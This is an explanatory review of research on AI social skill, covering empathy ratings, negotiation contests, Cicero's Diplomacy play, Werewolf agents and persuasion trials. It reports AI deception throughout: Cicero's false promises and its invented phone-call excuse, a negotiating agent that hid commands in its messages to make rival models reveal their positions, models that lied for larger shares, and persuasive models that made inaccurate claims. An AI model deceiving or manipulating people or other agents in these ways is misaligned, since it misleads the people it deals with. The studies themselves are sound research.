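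A reply that people rate lower may still help them just as much. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry's criticism of AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy can help a child who doesn't recognise it as genuine, and therapy can help people who dislike psychologists. By the same reasoning, the colleague might roll her eyes at an AI's sympathy and still feel calmer afterwards. To test this, an experiment would need to measure how calm she feels, not just how empathic she thought the reply was.

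### Does anyone end up better off?

The closest these experiments come to showing a benefit is a change in mood immediately after reading. In Yin and colleagues' data, people who read an AI reply were slightly more hopeful and slightly less distressed than those who read a human one. The source of the reply explained about 1% of the variation in hope and in distress, compared with 4% of the variation in feeling heard, and made no detectable difference to loneliness. Most of the AI's advantage was therefore in what people thought of the reply, with little effect on how they felt afterwards.

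Some of the benefit of a supportive conversation may come from putting a problem into words. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and felt closer to their partner whether they believed it was a person or a chatbot. If much of the benefit comes from talking, a chatbot with little skill could still help people a good deal, as long as it kept them talking.

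AI can also help by improving what people say to one another. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which an AI suggested improvements to people's replies to someone who wanted emotional support. Their replies became more empathetic than a comparison group's, especially among people who had found it difficult to respond with empathy. The trial did not measure whether the people who received the replies felt better. Rubin and colleagues' results also suggest that recipients would value the replies less if they suspected that an AI had helped.

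To find out whether AI support does lasting good, researchers need to randomly assign people to AI support or a comparison group and follow them for weeks or months. The comparison group determines what such a trial can show. If that group is on a waiting list, the trial can show that using the AI is better than waiting, but the improvement might come from regular attention or from expecting to get better. Comparing the AI with writing privately about the same problems would show how much the AI's replies add. Only a comparison with trained counsellors, who spend the same amount of time with people, could show whether the AI helps people more than professionals do.

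Repeated conversations would also test skills that a single written reply doesn't need, such as remembering what someone said last week or noticing when sympathy has stopped helping. Spoken conversations would add tone and timing. Yin, Ovsyannikova, Wenger, Kleinert and their colleagues all used written replies, from models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well write better replies, but these could make people feel more helped without helping them more. For example, the colleague might feel understood by a reply that encouraged her to send her boss an angry email.

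## Negotiation and strategy games, scored by who does better

A contest can be scored by its outcome, so it doesn't need raters. If a model keeps getting better prices than its opponents, nobody has to judge whether its remarks were perceptive. This matters most when testing for superhuman performance, because raters may not recognise skill greater than their own.

A player can win a negotiation game by calculating well, without social skill. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), players traded chips that they valued differently. Groups of "Bayesian" programs, which update their estimates by the rules of probability and calculate the best trade, captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains. Groups of people and of GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%.

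Players' results also depend on how others treat them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. All the players were people, but some were labelled as AI. In mixed groups, those labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mainly because they got worse terms when they joined a deal. If a model does as well as a person while bargaining openly as an AI, it may therefore be the better negotiator.

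### Claiming value and creating it

Suppose the colleague who missed out on promotion applies to another firm. She will move only for a package worth more to her than the £50,000 she earns now. The firm would pay at most £60,000 for someone who came to the office every day. Each day a week she works from home is worth £3,000 a year to her and costs the firm £1,000.

| Deal | Her gain | Firm's gain | Total |
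|---|---|---|---|
| £55,000, no home days | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| £57,000, no home days | £7,000 | £3,000 | £10,000 |
| £49,000, three home days | £8,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| £47,000, three home days | £6,000 | £10,000 | £16,000 |

If they bargain only over salary, every pound she gains costs the firm a pound. Negotiation researchers call winning a larger share of a fixed total "claiming" value. Adding three home days "creates" value, because they are worth £9,000 to her and cost the firm only £3,000. With those days and a salary of £49,000, both sides are £3,000 better off than in the first deal.

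A manager who notices how much she wants to work from home can offer the fourth deal. It leaves her £1,000 better off than the first, but doubles the firm's gain. Reading her priorities correctly raises the combined gain by £6,000 here, and the manager can use that insight to take most of the increase for the firm.

People often miss such trades. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each side privately about its interests and suggested a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. This shows the value of knowing both sides' priorities, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could work them out as an opponent, when people have good reason to hide them.

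### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students finishing MBA negotiation courses at an elite American business school. They measured how much each side gained over its best alternative to a deal, as in the table above, and what share of the total it took.

GPT-5 did clearly better than the students when they haggled over the price of a property, taking an average of 60.3% of the total in 68 negotiations. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead could have come from having the easier role.

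In 40 negotiations over several terms of a job, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned its tactics. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. GPT-5 was therefore competitive with skilled people, though the trial doesn't show how it would do against the best negotiators.

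These shares measure only how well each side claimed value. To measure how well they created it, the researchers had students negotiate a job offer with one another and had models negotiate with copies of themselves. Student pairs achieved 87% of the highest possible total, compared with 96% for GPT-5 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. But a copy may be unusually easy to understand, so GPT-5 might create less value with a person.

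Scoring by payoff can also reward lying. In negotiations between different models, those that lied more than their opponents, as judged by an AI, tended to get slightly larger shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price relies on claims nobody can check, such as a rival's quote.

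### A contest between 253 prompts

In the largest negotiation contest, AI agents negotiated only with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results compare ways of instructing one model, not the abilities of different models.

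Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached agreement more often. When there were several terms to trade, this earned them more points overall, although they got less than colder agents from the deals they made. Agents told to be dominant got more from each deal.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing models reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. This tactic wouldn't work on a person, and its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly, working out its own priorities and the other side's before negotiating. It ranked near the top for creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

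Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations with the agents, but calculated that they would need many more to rank the agents reliably. People and models gave negotiations fairly similar satisfaction ratings (a correlation of 0.54), so the benefits of warmth may partly carry over to people.

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright.

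Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planning module with a dialogue module, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe. It worked in four steps:

1. The planning module predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It chose Cicero's own move, and a move for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly make.
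3. The dialogue module, a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote a message to fit those moves.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who weren't told which player was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, and theirs was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It played at the level of a very good human player, but the results didn't show that it was better than the best.

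#### Did its talk help?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games between people and Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

Before each round of talks, players recorded the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if they then made a move they hadn't planned but someone had suggested. People's suggestions persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions. Cicero still won more, so its strength lay mostly in planning.

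In 180 games among copies of Cicero, being able to talk also made little difference. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 territories compared with sending random messages, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But Cicero may still have needed to talk in games with people, who might well have attacked a neighbour that never answered them.

#### Was it honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with examples from its games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to help defend it. A later change of plans can't explain the false promise, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise. In another game, it explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying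 it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke promises to people less often than people broke promises to one another, in 0.76% of messages compared with 1.5%. These figures are rough, because only about half of the broken promises their software detected were real. Yet people thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew that an AI was playing and became good at identifying it, which may explain some of their suspicion.

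The two sides partly measure different things. Cicero's messages usually matched the moves it was planning when it wrote them, but it could change those plans after any new message, and its filters held back information that would help an opponent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as deceptive because of what it led players to believe, regardless of what its designers intended. By that standard, a system can deceive people even if its developers train it to be honest, because the game rewards hiding an attack.

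#### Ordinary language models

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various models play 20 games each as France, always against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi-K2 when messages were banned, but about the same when they were allowed. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. No people took part, so the results don't show whether these models could match Cicero's record against human players.

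### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove one player. Players therefore have to lie convincingly as werewolves and detect lies as villagers.

Several trials have put AI players in games with people, but they don't show that models are better than expert players. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a trained agent playing with six people won about as often as a person did, although the people knew which player was the AI. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) reports that AI werewolves could fool other AI players but often made people suspicious. In *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), people identified GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time, but identified a model trained for the game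 less often than chance.

Newer results mostly come from games without human players. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to their public contests between models (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

Winning such games can also serve as a training signal. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate winning players. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in Werewolf and two similar games against the larger Gemma-3-27B, rewarding it only for winning. The two stages together raised its win rate from 33% to 81% in those games and from 39% to 54% in three it hadn't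 practised.

What it learned about deceiving others didn't carry over to a new opponent. The table shows the effect of the reinforcement learning in all six games.

| Role | Opponent | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players | Gemma (used in training) | 44% | 61% |
| Finding the hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 41% | 57% |
| Staying hidden | Gemma (used in training) | 52% | 74% |
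| Staying hidden | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model seems to have learned to fool Gemma in particular rather than players in general. It also began copying other players' remarks almost word for word, which people might find odd. In a wider set of 17 games, it improved mainly in those with hidden roles, so it probably learned a narrow skill rather than a general social ability.

### Why self-play works better in chess

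Chess programs can become superhuman by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some methods of self-play eventually find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, whether or not the opponent plays like a person.

Cooperation is different because a good move depends on what one's partner expects. Two programs that learn to drive only with each other might settle on the left side of the road. They would never collide in training, but they would be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right. Bakhtin and colleagues report that negotiating programs trained by self-play developed language that people couldn't understand. Even without messages, a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people because it didn't follow their norms.

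Cicero's developers addressed this by combining self-play with records of how people play. In simplified form, its planning module estimated the chance of each move as:

chance of a move ∝ how often people make it × e^(its expected score ÷ λ)

The higher the number λ is, the more closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people in some position keep a truce 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, even though attacking would score one more point. With λ at 10, the formula predicts an attack 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 1 it predicts 40%, and with λ at 0.25 it predicts 93%, as if the other player cared almost entirely about points.

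Language models start with extensive knowledge of how people talk, so they are less likely than earlier programs to invent a private language. But self-play can still fail. When He and colleagues had one model play both teams, it improved at first, then began producing endless text. Practising against a different model prevented this, but the model learned to exploit its opponent. Models trained to comfort simulated users have the same problem, because those users may not react as people would.

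Practising with people would solve this, but it is slow. Cicero's 40 games took 72 hours. Records of past conversations are a faster substitute, but they can't show how someone would have reacted to a different remark. A company whose model talks with millions of people can try different replies, so it could train social skill on people's reactions at a larger scale than any games laboratory.

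## Persuasion trials against ordinary people and experts

Researchers can measure whether an attempt at persuasion changes what the other person thinks or does, just as they can measure the outcome of a negotiation. Persuasion is also the social task with the best evidence that AI beats experts, though it is less clear whether AI wins because it is good with people.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

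*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. For example, if similar people ended at 53 after persuasion and at 40 after the control chat, the persuader's effect would be 13 points.

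The researchers instructed AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rely on information when persuading, and the models were more persuasive than every group of people tested.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
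| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human opponents were strong. The tournament began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that everyone argued about. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top performers in each of the three groups won up to £1,000.

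AI also won over a larger share of opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Whether AI beat the best individuals is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. But most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill well, so the method pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above AI's by the usual statistical test. If everyone were exactly as good as AI, about 16 would pass that test by luck. So none of these people seems to be better than AI, but a gifted politician or salesperson might be.

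### Slowing the AI down

The AI had an advantage in speed and length, which has little to do with understanding people. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by coaching the debaters and limiting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They also tested a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' original length and speed.

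Models don't keep to word limits reliably, so the researchers reset the limit each day:

new limit = (target − share done × average so far) ÷ (1 − share done)

The target was an average of 51 words per message. If a model's messages averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, its limit for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. The limited AI averaged 55 words overall.

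Coaching raised the debaters' effect by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and they still trailed the full-speed AI by 4.1 points. The limited AI trailed the full-speed AI by 4.2 points. It did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6.

AI's lead over the debaters therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write in a given time. That is an advantage in changing minds by text, but it isn't evidence of superhuman social skill. Even when limited to a human pace, AI equalled some of the world's best debaters after they had trained against it, so it is still an expert persuader.

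The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Long replies contain more arguments, while fast ones may hold people's attention or leave them less time to think of objections. The limit also equalized the length of messages but not of whole conversations. The limited AI averaged 6.4 exchanges and the coached debaters 4.7, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and they wrote about 280. If both had written the same amount, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive. But participants could leave after two exchanges, so keeping them talking may have taken some skill.

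The rules slowed people down too. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, but someone running a real campaign could do both.

### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won by supplying more information. Their software counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the full-speed AI and about 12 from the limited one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

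Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than all claims together. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered more than rapport. With the limited AI, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell 7 points and enjoyment fell 6, while the AI seemed more human. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening. These conversations changed minds no more than those based on facts.

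All this evidence is correlational. Persuaders who make more claims may also know more about the subject or think more clearly, and either could explain why they persuade people.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6, but the limited AI made about 12 and did no better. Each human claim was evidently more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose claims that suited the person or presented them more tactfully. So people may still have some advantage in social skill, which AI makes up for by making more claims.

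### Telling models how to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025, tested persuasive strategies more directly by assigning them at random. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and gave each model one of eight sets of instructions.

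Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The most personal strategies did worse than the simple instruction. These were deep canvassing, which encourages people to reflect on their own experiences without feeling judged, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values. This suggests that social skill is not the main source of AI's persuasiveness. However, the results show how well models carried out each strategy, not how well a skilled person would, and canvassers often share personal experiences, which a model doesn't have.

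The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They suspect that falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

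These experiments also bear on whether persuasion is a separate ability in models. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, other models drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Developers can therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, just as the Tencent researchers made a small model better at comforting simulated users.

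### Contrary evidence about facts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American policies, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Instructing the models to use information made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. The instruction increased the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17% to 20%, but cut GPT-5's share from 20% to 11%.

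Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations on their use of ten persuasion strategies. Prominent evidence and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's opinions moved. Opinions moved most when the model suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and less when it argued against the person or hedged.

This could mean that tact matters more than facts, but people's reactions could also have shaped what the models said. A model may suggest calling a representative only once someone agrees with it, and argue more with someone who resists. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not the number of claims. The models typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, so most people may already have been getting as much information as they could use.

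The models also beat real campaign advertisements. On the tuition policy, talking to a model raised support by 20 percentage points, while watching a 30-to-60-second video raised it by about 14. This comparison is useful for planning a campaign budget, but it is weak evidence of the models' skill, because the videos were short and couldn't answer objections.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

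Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion on questions with known answers. People earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. For each question, a persuader argued for one of two options, and about half the time that option was wrong. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

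Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them and 59.9% when a person did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% to 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% to 85.1%), where there was little room to improve. Another model, DeepSeek v3, did better than people only when arguing for wrong answers. Writing more may have helped here as well, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14.

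But Claude was worse than people at keeping its influence. Its lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth question. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. When quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions less often (60.5%, down from 72.6%). Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders.

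Claude's style may be one reason. Liu and colleagues linked part of its success to words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and a persuader who sounds certain may lose more trust when proved wrong. Claude also repeated its sentence patterns and rhetorical devices more than people did. However, the newer models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments used fewer words of certainty than people and still won, so AI doesn't need to sound certain to be persuasive. An adviser that was usually right would also lose less trust. Claude's influence didn't reliably decline on the questions where it argued for the correct answer.

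### Asking for money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, because people can change a survey rating without giving anything up. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve.

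Compared with a non-political chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Claude persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from larger donations. The canvassers were expert fundraisers, though presumably more used to talking than typing.

Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They also rated it higher on all 14 questions about what might have moved them to give, from stirring their emotions to explaining what a donation would do. These ratings don't show that empathy caused the donations. Someone who has just given away most of a bonus may think well of whoever persuaded them, and higher ratings on every question suggest a general good impression. The experiment also didn't include a limited AI, so throughput could explain much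 of the lead.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) controlled for length by comparing social media posts of at most 280 characters. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Each post by GPT-4.5 attracted 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for posts by people with training in behavioural science. In a second study, the model's posts attracted 13.3%, and posts by laypeople competing for a prize attracted 10.5%. AI is therefore still slightly more persuasive at equal length, at least compared with writers who aren't professional fundraisers.

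### Does knowing the person help?

A socially skilled persuader adapts to the other person. Researchers can test part of this skill by giving a model facts about someone and checking whether it becomes more persuasive.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI can be more persuasive than ordinary people. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving someone towards its side. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than people, and human opponents were no more persuasive when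 they had them.

GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences per stage and wrote less than its human opponents, so the volume of text can't explain this result. But the estimate is imprecise. The true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts only narrowly passed the usual statistical test (p = 0.04).

Larger experiments have found much smaller benefits from personalisation. In the 2025 experiments on 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations. These added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and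 Margetts later stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

Personalisation has worked somewhat better outside politics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues in which personalised ChatGPT messages about subjects such as exercise and charity had more influence than generic ones. Caffier and colleagues found that tailoring posts to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised donations from 11.1% to 13.7% of the bonus in one study but made no clear difference in the other.

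The benefits may be so small partly because demographic facts reveal little about a person. Two 50-year-old teachers who vote the same way may oppose a policy for different reasons. But one method in the 2025 experiments gave models each participant's own explanation of their view, and this didn't help much either. A model can also ask about someone's reasons during the conversation or infer them from what the person writes. These trials therefore measure the value of knowing more in advance, not skill at adapting during the conversation.

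A small experiment came closer to testing whether reading people's reactions helps a chatbot persuade them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked aloud with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, at first without the person's knowledge. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

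This doesn't show that the chatbot read people well. Whenever it received the data, it also received instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and those instructions may explain the result. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations. Wei and colleagues didn't check whether its guesses about people's emotions were right.

### Months later

Most of the change in opinion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, though the researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up as they had the experiments. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants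 received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers didn't detect that those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser gave more of it than the control group.

In the 2025 experiments, which followed up sooner, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A conversation shortly before an election could therefore matter more than one would expect from the ten-month figure. Because the effects lasted, participants were probably not just being polite or telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

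Nobody knows what repeated conversations would do. Each one might renew or strengthen the effect, or people might learn to discount what the AI says, as the quiz takers did.

### Speech, friends and long relationships

Text suits AI because AI can write more than people can in the same time. At a normal speaking pace, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few people would listen to several of those in a row. A spoken conversation would therefore remove much of this advantage, and it would also let people use their voices and notice hesitation.

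Even so, speech might not help people persuade as much as one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening over video didn't make people more persuasive.

The persuaders in all these conversations were strangers, so none of the trials compared AI with someone the participant already knew and trusted. Suppose the colleague who missed out on promotion is thinking of resigning, and her brother wants her to stay. An AI might write a better argument than his, but he remembers that she left her last job in anger and regretted it, she knows that he has nothing to gain, and he can raise the subject again next month. The trials also didn't test an AI that the participant had been confiding in for a year, which might have some of the brother's advantages.

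Participants had also agreed to a conversation and were being paid for it. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people to talk, and these trials didn't measure how well AI does that.

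## Evidence of manipulation and emotional dependence

The persuasion trials measured how much people's opinions changed, but not how fair the persuaders' methods were. Manipulation needs separate evidence, because a model could persuade people honestly, or lie constantly without persuading anyone.

Working out what a particular person is insecure about and exploiting it takes a lot of social skill, but an AI system can harm people with hardly any, by giving millions of them the same crude flattery. It could also keep someone company until they found it hard to manage without it, though it is less obvious how much skill that needs.

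### Do emotionally skilled people manipulate more?

In people, emotional skill seems to strengthen the motives they already have. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues tested this in two studies in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011). In one, participants rated how central kindness was to their identity, then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People who valued kindness took fewer points, especially if they were good at managing emotions.

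The other study, of 252 adults, measured Machiavellianism, the belief that manipulating people works and that results matter more than principles. Participants also reported whether they had mistreated people at work, for example by publicly embarrassing someone. Machiavellian participants reported treating colleagues worse, particularly if they were good at managing emotions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Côté distinguishes emotional intelligence from character.

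However, emotionally skilled people are less Machiavellian on average. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies and found that ability emotional intelligence correlates at −0.31 with Machiavellianism and −0.21 with psychopathy, but has no clear relation to narcissism.

These findings are compatible, as some invented figures show. Suppose that people mistreat a colleague this many times a year:

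| | Low emotional skill | High emotional skill |
|---|---|---|
| Not Machiavellian | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Machiavellian | 3.0 | 3.5 |

If 40% of unskilled people are Machiavellian, unskilled people average 2.4 incidents (0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 2.0). If 20% of skilled people are Machiavellian, skilled people average 1.9 (0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.5). Skilled people then average fewer incidents overall, even though skilled Machiavellians average the most of the four groups.

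The evidence that skill and bad motives combine in this way is inconsistent. Côté and colleagues found the effect for Machiavellianism, while Nagler, Reiter and colleagues, in *Is there a ‘‘dark intelligence’’?*, report that narcissism and psychopathy changed the link between emotional intelligence and manipulation in 594 people. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, which used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test in Germany and China, found the most manipulation among people who combined dark traits with skill at recognising emotions. But in Germany the relevant trait was narcissism among women and psychopathy among men.

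Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?*, conclude that emotional intelligence has no consistent direct link with manipulation but seems to interact with other traits. Their review probably overstates the dark side because it included only studies that found statistically significant effects.

The choice of questionnaire can reverse the result. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which pooled data on 5,687 people, found a correlation of 0.10 with one pair of questionnaires and −0.16 with another. These studies also rely mostly on people to report their own manipulation, which good manipulators might not admit.

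The negative correlation with Machiavellianism is mildly reassuring about people, but we can infer little about AI from it. A company or a criminal can instruct a model to pursue almost any goal, and the model will be equally skilled whichever goal it has.

### Giving a model a hidden goal

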